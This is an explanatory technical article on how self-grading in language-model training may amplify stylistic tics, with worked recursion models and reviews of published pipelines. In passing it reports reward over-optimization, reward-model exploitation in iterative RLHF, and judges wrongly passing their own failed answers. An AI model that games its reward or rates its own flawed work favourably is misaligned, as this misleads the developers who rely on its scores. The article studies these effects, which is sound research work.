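# Amplification of a Model's Own Style When It Grades Its Own Training Data

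## How a model can select its own training data

Amplification of a model's own style is a suspected side effect of how developers train large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers now use models to write much of the text that later models learn from and to judge which of that text to keep. If the judging model rates writing that resembles its own more highly, each cycle of writing, judging and training could make the next model's prose more uniform and its verbal habits more frequent.

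People used to write and rate the answers used for training because, according to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, early developers had no other source good enough. Models of GPT-4's generation could do both jobs well enough, and for less money. By Lambert's 2026 figures, a human preference judgement costs about a dollar or more, sometimes over ten, while a model's judgement costs less than a cent.

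### One prompt through the training methods

Developers first pretrain a model by adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, until it predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) well across an enormous body of text. The pretrained model can continue a document, but it doesn't consistently answer questions until later training teaches it to.

*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2025) includes two models' answers to the prompt "Please list the blue items". The prompt comes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare the answers of two models and vote for the better one. GPT-3.5-Turbo opened with a cheerful "Sure" and went straight into a numbered list that included jeans, blueberries and a shirt. GPT-4 first explained that, as a language model, it could not see the objects around the user. It then gave a similar list and invited the user to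 be more specific.

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers give the model a prompt and one finished answer, then adjust the weights to make each token of that answer more probable. If they use GPT-4's answer, the model learns the disclaimer as well as the details about the coffee mug and the blue pen, because the procedure doesn't separate wording from information. Human writers once supplied these answers, but Lambert writes that model-written text has largely replaced theirs for this kind of data.

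Preference training needs two answers to the same prompt and a verdict on which is better. The Arena voter picked GPT-3.5-Turbo's list, which makes that list the "chosen" answer and GPT-4's the "rejected" one. Developers can collect many such pairs and train a reward model on them, a model that gives any answer a score. In the most common type, the Bradley-Terry reward model, the gap between two scores sets the predicted probability that answer *a* beats answer *b*:

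P(*a* beats *b*) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_a − r_b))

If two answers have equal scores, each has a predicted 50% chance of winning the vote, and a one-point lead raises that chance to about 73%. Training adjusts the scores so that the predictions fit the recorded verdicts as closely as possible. If voters keep rejecting answers with disclaimers, such answers end up with lower scores, whatever the voters' reasons.

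In the reinforcement learning stage that follows, the model in training writes new answers to the blue-items prompt, the reward model scores each one as a whole, and the update makes high-scoring answers more probable. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Because the model is trained on its own writing, the process can only strengthen habits that already appear in its answers at least occasionally.

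Direct preference optimization (DPO) reaches for the same goal without an intermediate reward model or a reinforcement-learning loop. It works directly on the pairs. Write π for the model in training, π₀ for a frozen copy of the starting model, *c* for the chosen answer and *r* for the rejected one. DPO minimizes

−log σ( β [ log(π(*c*)/π₀(*c*)) − log(π(*r*)/π₀(*r*)) ] )

where σ is the same S-shaped function as in the reward model and β is a constant that governs how far the model may move from its starting copy. The loss falls when the chosen answer gains probability relative to the rejected one. Since the two blue-items answers differ mainly in the disclaimer, the disclaimer is most of what this pair can teach.

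Rejection sampling is a simpler method in which the model writes several answers to each prompt, a reward model scores them, and developers fine-tune the model on the highest-scoring ones. In an example by Lambert, four answers to one prompt score 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, and only the first goes into the training set. Developers can instead select the highest-scoring answers across all prompts. In Lambert's example of five prompts, this keeps two answers to one prompt and none to another, so the scores also affect which topics the model trains on. Best-of-N sampling generates and scores answers in the same way, but it does so when a user asks a question and doesn't change the model's weights.

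All the preference methods need judgments about which answer is better, and in AI feedback a model supplies them. The model receives the prompt and two answers labeled A and B, often with a written principle to apply, and names the better one. According to Lambert, Anthropic's Constitutional AI is the earliest large-scale case on record. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data has high noise and low bias, while model-made preference data has low noise and high bias. This difference matters for style because scattered errors by many people tend to cancel out over a large dataset, whereas one model's bias can recur in every label it produces.

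A grader is any model, including a reward model, that scores or ranks candidate answers. Many papers call it a "judge". In self-grading, the grader is the model being trained, an earlier version of it, or a closely related model. A round is one pass of generating answers, selecting among them, and training on the result.

Self-preference is a grader's tendency to rate its own outputs higher than their quality warrants. When Wataoka and colleagues had GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-Turbo judge the blue-items pair, each model picked its own answer. Only GPT-4's verdict counts as self-preference, because the human voter also preferred GPT-3.5-Turbo's plain list. Without some outside measure of quality, the two verdicts would look alike.

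### Style, content and quality

Style is how an answer presents its information, including word choice, sentence shape, length, headings, bullet points and tone. Content is the information itself, and quality is how well the whole answer serves the person who asked. A stylistic fingerprint is the set of word choices, formatting and phrasing that lets a person or a classifier identify a model's text. A tic is a single word, phrase or device that a model overuses. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) documents a tic in ChatGPT, whose use of the word "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. A fingerprint can be as inconspicuous as a steady preference for three-sentence paragraphs.

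These definitions are hard to apply. GPT-4's disclaimer is style because it is a stock phrase, but it is also content because it tells the user something true. The user asked for "the" blue items, as if pointing at something, so readers could disagree about whether the disclaimer is a useful caution or clutter. Wataoka and colleagues judge both answers to be of high quality and attribute GPT-4's verdict to its own policy and stylistic preferences. That interpretation is reasonable, but others are possible.

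Statistics can partly separate style from substance. In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang modelled each Arena vote as the result of the competing models' strength and the differences between their answers in length, headers, bold text and lists. They divided each length difference by the combined length of the two answers, so 520 tokens against 500 is a gap of 0.02, while 40 against 20 is 0.33. Length was the dominant style factor. When they controlled for style, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models of the day, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose.

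Those were human votes, so people as well as machine graders favor length and formatting. Li and colleagues point out that the correction is limited because step-by-step reasoning makes an answer longer and can also make it better, and a regression on past votes cannot fully separate the two effects. Arena's *Sentiment Control*, which later extended the correction to emotional tone, gives the same warning, since positive answers may also be better ones.

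Lambert goes further and argues that style is "intertwined" with the information. He shows two answers to a question about reinforcement learning from human feedback, one from an SFT model in the Tülu 3 family and one from the same model after DPO. The answers contain similar information, but the DPO answer is longer and uses numbered points under bold headings. Some readers would find it easier to use, and for them the change in style improves the quality.

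In fiction, a preference for style is even harder to separate from a preference for quality. *Style over Story* (2025) had language models choose among possible constraints on a narrative and found that they strongly preferred constraints on style to those on story elements. To test whether the models were choosing what they could execute most easily, the paper had GPT-4.1 pick 20 constraints out of 200, once for overall narrative quality and once for ease of execution. GPT-4.1 picked fewer style constraints when the criterion was ease, which counts against that explanation. But the paper also notes that traditional narrative theory treats style as the core device by which an author establishes a voice, and on that view a preference for style is partly a preference for quality.

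Even so, graders' verdicts are not a safe measure of quality. *Style Outweighs Substance*, a study of alignment benchmarks, found no correlation between LLM judges' preferences and more concrete measures of alignment. For someone auditing a pipeline, a rise in a grader's scores could therefore mean better answers or only answers closer to the grader's preferences.

### The suspected loop

Suppose a model opens some of its answers to the blue-items prompt with the disclaimer, leaves it out of others, and then grades them all itself. The loop would run as follows.

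1. The model writes a batch of candidate answers, and they carry its style. Fingerprint measurements test this link, by checking whether a classifier can pick out the model's text and which features give it away.
2. The grader favours the answers with the disclaimer because they are familiar, beyond anything they gain in usefulness. Tests of self-preference examine this link. They need human ratings, checkable answers or matched pairs to hold quality steady.
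3. The favoured answers become training data, so the disclaimer is more common in the training set than it was among the candidates. A count before and after selection tests this link.
4. The next model trains on that set and writes the disclaimer more often. The test is to give the old and new models the same unseen prompts and compare how often the trait appears. Measures of lexical diversity (variety of words and phrases) and semantic diversity (variety of ideas) pick up a general narrowing that a count of one trait would miss.
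5. The new model writes the next batch, and perhaps grades it. Amplification means that a trait grows stronger or more frequent from one round to the next, and only an experiment over several rounds can show whether growth continues, levels off or reverses.

Wataoka and colleagues used perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a given model, to explain why a grader might favour familiar text. Low perplexity means that the model could easily have produced the text itself. Most of the open models they tested rated low-perplexity answers more favourably than people did, whether or not the grader had written them. If this explanation is right, a grader can favour its own work without recognizing it, because its own work tends to have low perplexity. The explanation could not be tested on GPT-4, which showed the strongest self-preference of the eight models in the study, because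 its perplexities were unavailable. The additional Llama models they tried, up to Llama 3.1, showed the same leaning, but all of these models are now old.

The perplexity result matters more to the loop than the main finding about self-preference. Researchers usually measure self-preference by having a grader compare its own answer with another model's. In rejection sampling, every candidate comes from the same model, so a preference for its own answers over another model's can't favor one candidate over another. But a grader that prefers low perplexity would still pick the model's most typical answers and pass over the unusual ones.

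### Three claims that need separate evidence

Discussions of self-grading often run together three claims:

- Models favour their own text.
- Training narrows a model's style.
- The favouritism causes the narrowing.

Evidence that models favour their own text is fairly strong. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) had models mark answers against criteria that a program can check, which removes most of the doubt about whether an answer deserved its mark. When an answer failed a criterion, judges could be more than 50% more likely to wrongly pass it if they had written it. They note that the bias extends to answers from other models in the judge's family, so self-grading has to include those cases too. But these errors are about correctness, so they do not show that the judge prefers a style, much less that a model trained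 on its verdicts would write differently.

A model's style can narrow without self-preference. Arena voters favour longer answers, so a model trained only on human verdicts could drift towards long answers. Repeatedly training a model on its own outputs can also make rare styles rarer, which is one form of what researchers call model collapse. Self-preference is therefore only one possible cause when a model's prose grows more uniform.

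To show that the grader causes a model's style to narrow, an experiment has to change the grader and keep everything else the same. The code that accompanies Lambert's textbook contains a useful control, although its purpose is to check whether a reward model improves accuracy in mathematics. Each run that trains on the best-scoring answers is paired with one that trains on answers picked at random. In a test of style, the random run would still train on the model's own writing, but without the influence of the grader's preferences. If style narrows equally in both runs, the grader is not the cause. If it narrows more in the graded run, the grader contributes, but the comparison doesn't show whether the grader's relation to the model matters. An unrelated grader might have the same preferences or different ones; *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports that bias towards long answers varies between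 model families.

OpenAI reported that a reward meant to encourage a playful personality gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins. The word spread to answers where that reward had never applied, and it appeared in the fine-tuning data of a later model. This is very close to the loop described above, but OpenAI does not report that the model was grading itself.

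## Where models grade their own outputs in documented pipelines

A pipeline can contain several graders, so finding self-grading requires checking each stage. Five questions cover the details that matter for style.

1. Who writes the candidates? The answer should name a model version, because two versions from one developer can have different habits.
2. Who grades them, and how closely is the grader related to the writer?
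3. What criterion does the grader apply, and who wrote it?
4. Do the weights carry over? Continual training starts each round from the last round's weights, so a habit stays in the model unless something trains it out. Reset training starts each round from the same initial model, so a habit can return only through the data.
5. What human data remain? A pipeline can keep human prompts after it has dropped human answers and ratings.

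The same questions apply to stages that don't look like grading, such as choosing training problems. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes training NVIDIA's Nemotron to write olympiad proofs. The developers kept 9,597 problems that Nemotron solved in one to three of four attempts, as judged by DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. An auditor who looked only at the reward would miss that DeepSeek's judgments helped determine which problems Nemotron trained on. Model-written text can also enter the training data before any grading begins. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports filtering auto-generated pages out of its web data to lower the risk of model collapse.

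### How much the criterion leaves to taste

In an open comparison, the grader only has to pick the better of two answers, so it can choose for any reason. GPT-4 could prefer the blue-items answer with the disclaimer for its caution, its tone or its familiarity, and the label would be the same.

In rubric grading, the grader checks an answer against a list of weighted criteria. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) gives a formula that turns the verdicts into a reward:

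r = Σ w_k z_k / Σ max(w_k, 0)

Here z_k is 1 if the judge finds that the answer meets criterion *k* and 0 if not. The weight w_k can be negative, to penalize a fault. Suppose a rubric for the blue-items prompt gives 3 points for at least five blue objects, 1 for clear organization and −1 for boilerplate. A clear list of five blue objects with the disclaimer scores (3 + 1 − 1)/4 = 0.75 if the judge counts the disclaimer as boilerplate, and 1 if it doesn't. The judge has little discretion in counting the objects, but whether the list is clear and whether the disclaimer is boilerplate are still matters of taste.

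Splitting a judgment into criteria reduces random error. In *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026) calculate that if the errors on the criteria are independent and each has variance τ², the error in the reward has variance τ² Σw_k² / (Σw_k)², where w_k is the weight of criterion k. With five equally weighted criteria, that is a fifth of τ². Systematic errors do not shrink this way, since a grader's bias toward a certain phrase could raise its scores for clarity, completeness and tone at once.

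The model that writes a rubric can influence style too. In Bhattarai and colleagues' experiment, GPT-OSS-120B wrote questions and rubrics from a collection of about 100,000 scientific and technical documents, and the smaller GPT-OSS-20B used them to grade the answers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The grader and the graded model come from different families, so this isn't self-grading. But each criterion came with expected keywords, so Llama could have picked up GPT-OSS's vocabulary from the rubric even if the grader had no stylistic preference. Similarly, in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026), GPT-4o proposes rubrics and GPT-OSS-120B applies them. The paper warns that optimization can amplify even small systematic biases in scoring.

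A checkable reward replaces the grader's opinion with a program, which might compare a final number with the right answer or run tests on code. It has to be a program because Pombal and colleagues found self-preference in models that marked answers against checkable criteria. A program has no stylistic preferences, but it measures only what the check covers. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues, 2026) describes Gnani-Evon, a model for English and eight Indian languages trained on four sets of checkable tasks. The model improved at mathematics, science and instruction following, but the rewards did not require it to answer in the language of the question. On a test of extracting answers from Indian-language texts, the share of its answers in English rose from 8.7% to 91.7%.

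### Constitutional AI

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) used AI feedback to make an Anthropic assistant less harmful. In the supervised phase, an assistant trained on human ratings to be helpful answered prompts meant to provoke harmful replies. It then criticized and rewrote each answer four times, following principles drawn at random from a set of 16. The researchers fine-tuned a pretrained model on the rewritten answers and on the assistant's replies to ordinary requests. The assistant did not rank answers in this phase, but it wrote every answer used for training. The new model did not start from the assistant's weights, so the assistant's style could reach it only through the text.

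In the reinforcement learning phase, the new model wrote two answers to each prompt, and a "feedback model" chose between them using one of 16 principles. One principle was to choose the answer that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The researchers trained a reward model on 182,831 of these comparisons for harmlessness and 135,296 human comparisons, which covered only helpfulness.

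Bai and colleagues call the feedback model "independent", but they also write that "the language model itself" supplies the labels. In the main version, the feedback model was a pretrained model from the same series as the model it graded. The two were therefore closely related, but the feedback model had no assistant training and may not have shared the assistant's style. In another version, where the grader reasoned step by step, they used the helpful assistant instead. This was closer to self-grading, because the helpful assistant had also written the answers that the new model learned to imitate.

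The reasoned verdicts tended to be nearly certain, so the researchers limited the recorded probabilities to between 40% and 60%. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 99% preference corresponds to a score gap of about 4.6, and a 60% preference to a gap of 0.4. Without the limit, the trained models learned to give more extreme responses.

Models trained for too long could also add boilerplate such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to their answers to most hostile prompts. Bai and colleagues attribute this to over-optimization of the reward. A principle that asks for politeness and friendliness already favors reassurance, so self-preference isn't needed to explain the boilerplate. Rewording the principles to discourage over-reaction seemed to help, though they judged this only by reading the outputs. According to an interview quoted in Lambert's *An Introduction to Character Training*,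 Anthropic later adapted the method for character training, in which Claude ranks its own replies.

### Self-Rewarding Language Models

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) had one model both write and score answers. They first fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of grading that agreed with human rankings. In each round, a separate fixed model wrote new prompts. The model in training wrote four answers to each prompt and scored every answer three times on a five-point rubric. The answers with the highest and lowest average scores became a DPO pair.

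The first self-graded round used 3,964 pairs and the second 6,942, and each round started from the previous round's weights. But the researchers used a model from outside the loop, Claude 2, to compare checkpoints and decide when to stop training.

The rubric favored the style of an AI assistant, so any grader that followed it would have done the same, whether or not the grader was related to the model. An answer could earn its third point whether or not it sounded like an AI assistant, but to earn the fourth it had to be "clearly written from an AI Assistant's perspective". The rubric's wording also had a large effect on accuracy. Before any training on grading examples, the model agreed with human rankings on 65.1% of pairs with this rubric and 26.6% with another five-point rubric.

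GPT-4 preferred the three successive models' answers to GPT-4 Turbo's 9.94%, 15.38% and 20.44% of the time. The answers' average length also rose, from 1,092 to 1,552 and then 2,552, and Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that length may account for some of the improvement. The rubric encouraged both length and brevity, since its fourth point rewarded answering "comprehensively" and its fifth ruled out "extraneous information".

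This is a well-documented case of a self-grading loop amplifying a trait. But the researchers did not run the same loop with an unrelated grader, so the trait could have grown because of the rubric, a bias that many graders share, or self-preference.

A later experiment suggests that developers can prevent answers from growing longer. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) includes a self-rewarding baseline with length control, which in the first round discarded pairs whose chosen answer exceeded 2,500 characters. Average length appears to have stayed near 1,550 characters over four rounds. The training settings differed from Yuan and colleagues', so comparing the two experiments doesn't isolate the filter's effect. In Yuan and colleagues' experiment, the grader's agreement with human rankings rose from 78.7% to 81.7% over three models, whereas the later baseline agreed with people slightly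 less after the fourth round than after the first.

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a purer form of self-grading, in which the reward for an answer is the logarithm of the probability that the current model gives it. If the model is four times as likely to write the blue-items answer with the disclaimer as without it, the version with the disclaimer gets a reward that is higher by log 4, or about 1.4. Training then makes that version even more likely. The reward favours the model's typical answers by definition, rather than through a bias in the grader. Answers would probably get shorter, however, since each extra token lowers an answer's total probability.

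Lower cost gives developers a reason to accept self-grading. In *Grad2Reward* (2026), a small Qwen model did nearly as well on four benchmarks when it judged its own answers as when larger models judged them. But two of those larger judges were also Qwen models, so only the run with a Llama judge compares self-grading with an unrelated grader. The benchmark scores also don't measure whether the model's prose became less varied.

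### Graders in developers' technical reports

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes self-grading in a production model. External tools supplied the reward where they could easily verify an answer, as in some coding and mathematics tasks. For more general tasks, DeepSeek-V3 voted on answers with the help of written "constitutional" inputs. DeepSeek thus used self-grading where answers were hardest to check and style could most influence the verdict. The developers credit the method with a significant gain in subjective evaluations, but their one-paragraph account doesn't give the constitutional inputs, the number of votes or the version of the model that voted.

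*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) emphasizes verifiable tasks. Its developers attribute essentially all of their post-training gains to better synthesized data and environments, which come with reference solutions and reward signals. An auditor of such a pipeline would need to ask who writes the reference solutions, because a model that imitates them can pick up their style even if no grader judges style.

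A pipeline becomes self-grading when its developers replace outside judges with their own models, even if the rubrics and training method stay the same. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes models that Thomson Reuters developed by continuing to train open-weight Qwen models. The team used open-weight models as judges and writes that its own models may replace them in future versions. If any of the current judges is a Qwen model, it is already closely related to Thomson, which starts from Qwen's weights.

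In a study that did not lead to a release, Raj and colleagues trained a branch of their Indic model against a separate judge with 26 billion parameters. Although the judge beat a model nine times its size on RM-Bench, a test of reward models, optimizing against it displaced some of the trained model's other capabilities. The researchers needed a further stage of distillation to restore 81% of them.

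The table sets out the main cases. "Not stated" refers to the developer's account of the grading step.

| Pipeline | Writer of candidates | Grader | Criterion | Weights and human data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues, reinforcement phase | Model fine-tuned on AI revisions | Pretrained relative, or the helpful assistant | Comparison under one of 16 principles | Continues from the supervised phase; human helpfulness ratings |
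| Yuan and colleagues | Model in training | Same model | Five-point rubric | Carry over each round; human answers and rankings at the start |
| *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, general tasks | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-V3, by vote; version not stated | Constitutional inputs; contents not stated | Not stated |
| Bhattarai and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | GPT-OSS-20B | Weighted rubric by GPT-OSS-120B | Starts from Llama's weights; scientific and technical documents |
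| Chen and colleagues | Models built on Qwen | Open-weight models | Rewards include accurate citation | Starts from Qwen's weights; data from human experts |
| Raj and colleagues, released model | Gnani-Evon | Automatic checks | Four sets of checkable tasks | Starts from NVIDIA's Nemotron weights |

Public documents are least informative about the training that most directly shapes style. Lambert writes that character training remained largely unexplored in the public literature as of mid-2026, and that outsiders can't tell whether laboratories do what they say they will. OpenAI's account of the personality reward behind its models' references to goblins is a partial exception. A developer can fill these gaps from its own training logs, which an outside auditor would have to request.

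## Calculating whether a preferred style grows from round to round

An auditor can use training logs to measure how often a tic appears in the candidate answers and in the answers the grader selects. With those two rates, the auditor can roughly forecast whether the tic will spread, how fast, and how much anchor data (text from outside the loop) would hold it back.

### One tic and two answers

Suppose that a share *p* of a model's answers contain a tic, such as the disclaimer in GPT-4's answer to the blue-items prompt. The model writes two answers to each prompt, the grader picks one, and the next model trains on the picks. Both answers contain the tic with probability p², and then the selected answer must contain it too. Exactly one contains it with probability 2p(1 − p), and the grader picks that one with probability *q*, the tic's selection advantage. If the next model writes the tic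 exactly as often as the selected answers contain it, its rate is

p′ = p² + 2q·p(1 − p) = p + (2q − 1)p(1 − p)

The tic becomes more common if q is above one half and less common if q is below it. The change is largest when half the answers contain the tic, because the grader is then most often choosing between an answer with the tic and one without it.

With q = 0.55 and p = 10%, the first round adds 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.9 percentage points. Each increase makes the next one slightly larger, so the rate is about 23% after ten rounds and passes 50% in round 23. The table starts every case at 10%.

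| q | After 1 round | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 9.1% | 6.2% | 3.8% |
| 0.55 | 10.9% | 15.2% | 22.6% |
| 0.60 | 11.8% | 22.1% | 42.6% |
| 0.70 | 13.6% | 40.3% | 84.9% |

These numbers illustrate the arithmetic and don't describe any real pipeline. The calculation assumes that the next model copies the selected data exactly, q never changes, and every prompt is equally likely to produce the tic. It also assumes that each answer either has the tic or lacks it, and that the dataset is large enough for chance not to matter.

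To estimate q from a log, an auditor can take the pairs in which only one answer has the tic and count how often the grader picked that answer. This needs a lot of data. At p = 10%, only about 180 of 1,000 pairs would qualify, so the estimate would have a standard error of about 0.04, and a true value of 0.55 would be hard to distinguish from 0.5. With 10,000 pairs, the standard error falls to about 0.01.

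### Adding anchor data

Let anchor data make up a share *h* of each round's training set, and let *a* be the rate of the tic in that data. The rate in the next model becomes

p′ = (1 − h)[p + (2q − 1)p(1 − p)] + ha

With q = 0.55, h = 0.2 and a = 0.1, the tic no longer takes over. It rises from 10% to 14% in ten rounds and settles near 15%, where the anchor lowers its share as much as the grader raises it. The anchor doesn't return the tic to 10% because the grader selects for it in every round.

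A new tic that never occurs in the anchor data spreads only if (1 − h)2q is greater than 1. Each round, while the tic is rare, selection multiplies its rate by about 2q and dilution multiplies it by 1 − h. At q = 0.55, an anchor share above about 9% stops the tic from spreading. With a 5% share, it spreads more slowly and its rate settles at about 47%.

The content of the anchor therefore matters as much as its size. A 20% anchor that contains the tic at a rate of 10% leaves it at 15%, whereas a 20% anchor without the tic eliminates it. Recent web text may be a poor anchor if it already contains the phrases the developer wants to suppress.

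### The same q can have different causes

A selection advantage above one half doesn't show that the grader likes the tic. Suppose that 60% of the answers with the disclaimer are good and 50% of the answers without it are good. An impartial grader picks the good answer when only one is good and flips a coin otherwise. Its selection advantage for the disclaimer is

q = ½ + (0.6 − 0.5)/2 = 0.55

This is the same value as before, so the tic follows the same curve as long as the gap in quality persists. This holds whether the grader is a person, an unrelated model or the model itself.

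The gap may close, however, if the next model copies the quality of the selected answers as well as their wording. Bad answers then become rare, and the impartial grader's selections favor the disclaimer less and less. In this example the tic would level off just below 12%, its share among the good answers at the start. A grader biased toward the disclaimer itself would keep raising that share. But anchor data can also make a tic level off, so the shape of the curve isn't enough to tell the two graders apart without a separate test that holds quality steady.

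### Many candidates and many rewards

The general theory comes from research on images. Users of the image generator Midjourney see four pictures for each request and choose one to enlarge. The training dataset JourneyDB contains these enlarged pictures. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when developers repeatedly retrain a model on outputs chosen this way.

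In their model, a generator produces K candidates x₁ to x_K, each with a reward r, and the selector picks candidate k with probability

e^r(x_k) / [e^r(x₁) + … + e^r(x_K)]

This extends the Bradley-Terry formula from two candidates to K. If K is 2 and the tic adds a fixed amount δ to an answer's reward, then q = 1/(1 + e^−δ) and the general theory reduces to the recursion above. A q of 0.55 corresponds to a δ of only 0.2.

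Larger pools make selection stronger. In the limit of very many candidates, each round multiplies the odds of the tic by e^δ. A bonus of δ = 0.2 would then raise the tic's frequency from 10% to about 45% in ten rounds, twice the level that two candidates produce.

Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of e^r rises in every round by at least

[(K − 1)/K] × Var(e^r) / e^r*

where r* is the highest reward the initial model can reach. The model improves fastest while its outputs differ most in reward. Selection uses up those differences, so the variance falls to zero and only outputs with the highest reward remain. This is a collapse in the variety of rewards, which is narrower than a collapse in variety of every kind. Among the outputs that tie for the highest reward, the initial proportions survive. If a grader cared about the disclaimer and nothing else, every answer would end up with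 a disclaimer, but the mix of other traits within such answers would stay as it was. Real graders rarely give many different answers exactly the same score, though, and without ties a single answer to each prompt would take over.

With reference data, the paper's term for anchor data, the average reward still ends up above its starting level, but the model can drift only a limited distance from the reference if the reference share exceeds (K − 1)/K. This is half the data with two candidates and three quarters with four. A grader favors a rare tic most strongly by picking it whenever it appears, which makes it about K times as common. Dilution cancels this growth if (1 − h)K is below 1, which is the same threshold, so the threshold protects against even the strongest possible preference. The mild preference in the earlier example needed an anchor of only 9%.

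Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025), in *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation*, extend these results to raters who are inconsistent and disagree with one another. They prove that, above the same threshold, the loop approaches a single end state from any starting point, and each round multiplies the remaining distance by at most K(1 − h). Below the threshold, it is an open question whether the loop always settles when K is finite. Without reference data, the end state is unstable, since a small change in reward can lead to a completely different result. In the recursion, for example, a tic with q = 0.501 eventually takes over, while one with q = 0.499 dies out.

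Ferbach and colleagues also ran experiments on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. In every round they generated 50,000 images and kept 2,500. When the reward favored airplanes, the generator ended up producing almost nothing else. In a second experiment, the reward was a classifier's confidence, regardless of class. The mix of classes still became increasingly uneven, because the classifier was more confident about some classes than others. Mixing in real images kept the classes roughly balanced. The second experiment is the closer parallel to style, since a grader that rewards clarity or confidence could amplify a tic that nobody asked for. However, the experiments used images and toy data and did not test language models.

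### When the preference follows the model

In self-grading, the grader can change along with the model, so q may not stay constant. If graders favor familiar text, as Wataoka and colleagues' perplexity results suggest, a tic could gain a larger advantage as it becomes more common. Suppose q = ½ + p/2. At p = 10%, q is 0.55 as before, so the first round is the same, but after ten rounds the tic reaches 37% instead of 23%.

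The outcome now also depends on how common the tic is at the start. With a 10% anchor that lacks the tic, a tic that starts below about 13% disappears, while one that starts above that level moves toward 87%. A preference for familiar text is therefore much better at entrenching an established tic than at starting a new one. An anchor share above 20% removes the tic from any starting point.

The log-probability reward in *Why Self-Rewarding Works* is an extreme case. If each prompt had only two possible answers, one with the tic and one without, q would equal p under Bradley-Terry selection. After one round, a tic that appeared in 10% of answers would fall to about 3%, and one that appeared in 60% would rise to about 65%. For its own training method, the paper proves that the model, given enough samples and rounds, puts nearly all its probability on its single most likely answer to most prompts.

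The paper describes this as a success, but it overstates the result by calling it a safeguard against a flawed initial model amplifying its biases. The proof shows only that the initial model's lack of confidence stops mattering. In its exact form, the update raises every answer's probability to a power greater than one and rescales the results, so the initial model's most probable answer stays the most probable. If that answer contains a tic, the tic becomes nearly certain to appear.

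Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, study human users whose tastes drift toward what a model shows them. Their model describes each output by a list of features, *φ*, and represents taste as a set of weights on those features, *w*. After every round the weights move a fraction *β* of the way toward the average features of the new model's outputs:

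w′ = (1 − β)w + β × (average φ)

Without reference data, any single output can become the end state. If an output starts with a large enough lead in both the model's probabilities and the users' taste, the model eventually produces only that output, and the users' taste becomes fixed on it. With enough reference data, the system reaches the same end state from any starting point.

In a CIFAR-10 experiment by Wei and colleagues, users who initially preferred airplanes drove the share of airplanes from about 10% to over 95% in 20 rounds, and an initial preference for cats drove the model toward cats. When 90% of each training batch was real images, the classes stayed close to equal in both cases. When half was real images, four classes that the researchers wanted to protect fell from about 10% each to between 6% and 8%.

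The experiment is weak evidence about drifting taste in particular, because taste moved only 1% of the way per round and over 80% of the original preference remained at the end. A fixed preference for airplanes or cats would also have sent the two runs in different directions. The paper does report that lock-in persisted when the speed of drift varied. The proof also requires much stricter conditions than the experiment used. It always needs more than five sixths reference data, and at the strength of preference used in the main runs, it would allow less than one part in a billion of selected data. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the stability at 90%, which is an experimental finding.

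A reward model can change too, if developers keep retraining it on outputs of the model it scores. According to *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026), the model in training finds outputs that the reward model wrongly scores highly, and feedback on those outputs reinforces the error. The paper's remedy penalizes updates according to how they would influence the next reward model, and it prevented the problem in a pipeline built on Llama-3.2-1B. So a developer can't assume that retraining a reward model will stop it from scoring a stylistic tic too highly.

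### Several models in one loop

Models also train on one another's text. In the recursion, this text acts like anchor data whose tic rate *a* changes from round to round. It limits a tic only as long as the other model doesn't have the same tic.

*When and How Human Curation Backfires* (Zhang, Wei and Zhang, 2026) analyzes two models that learn from real data, their own outputs and each other's outputs. It proves that the pair settles at a single stable point if both use enough real data. The proof assumes that each model's training loss is bowl-shaped, with one minimum. This is not true of language models, but the paper reports that its findings seem to hold without the assumption.

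Selection can have the opposite of its intended effect in such a system. Zhang and colleagues trained two image generators on CIFAR-10, one with a selector that preferred warm colors and the other with one that preferred cool colors. They then raised the share of selected data in the warm model's training set from 50% to 60%. This made the model's images score higher on warmth when at most 30% of its synthetic data came from the cool model, but lower when more did. The paper also gives an algebraic example of such a reversal, but it is less convincing because repeating the example's update drives the two models away from the stable point at which the reversal is supposed to occur.

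Zhang and colleagues also tested two copies of a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. One learned to summarize long articles and the other to paraphrase short texts, and each trained only on data from the other. Their scores on their own tasks barely changed, but each model did better by its own criterion when given the other's type of input. An auditor who tests for a tic on only one type of prompt could similarly miss a change that appears on another. Both studies concern preferences that act at the same time. Loops that alternate between conflicting preferences belong in the discussion of choosing graders from other model families.

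### Which assumptions fail for language models

Exact copying is the assumption most likely to fail in supervised fine-tuning. Suppose that a model moves only a fraction *e* of the way from its starting habits to those in the selected data. In continual training, the rate becomes

p′ = p + e(2q − 1)p(1 − p)

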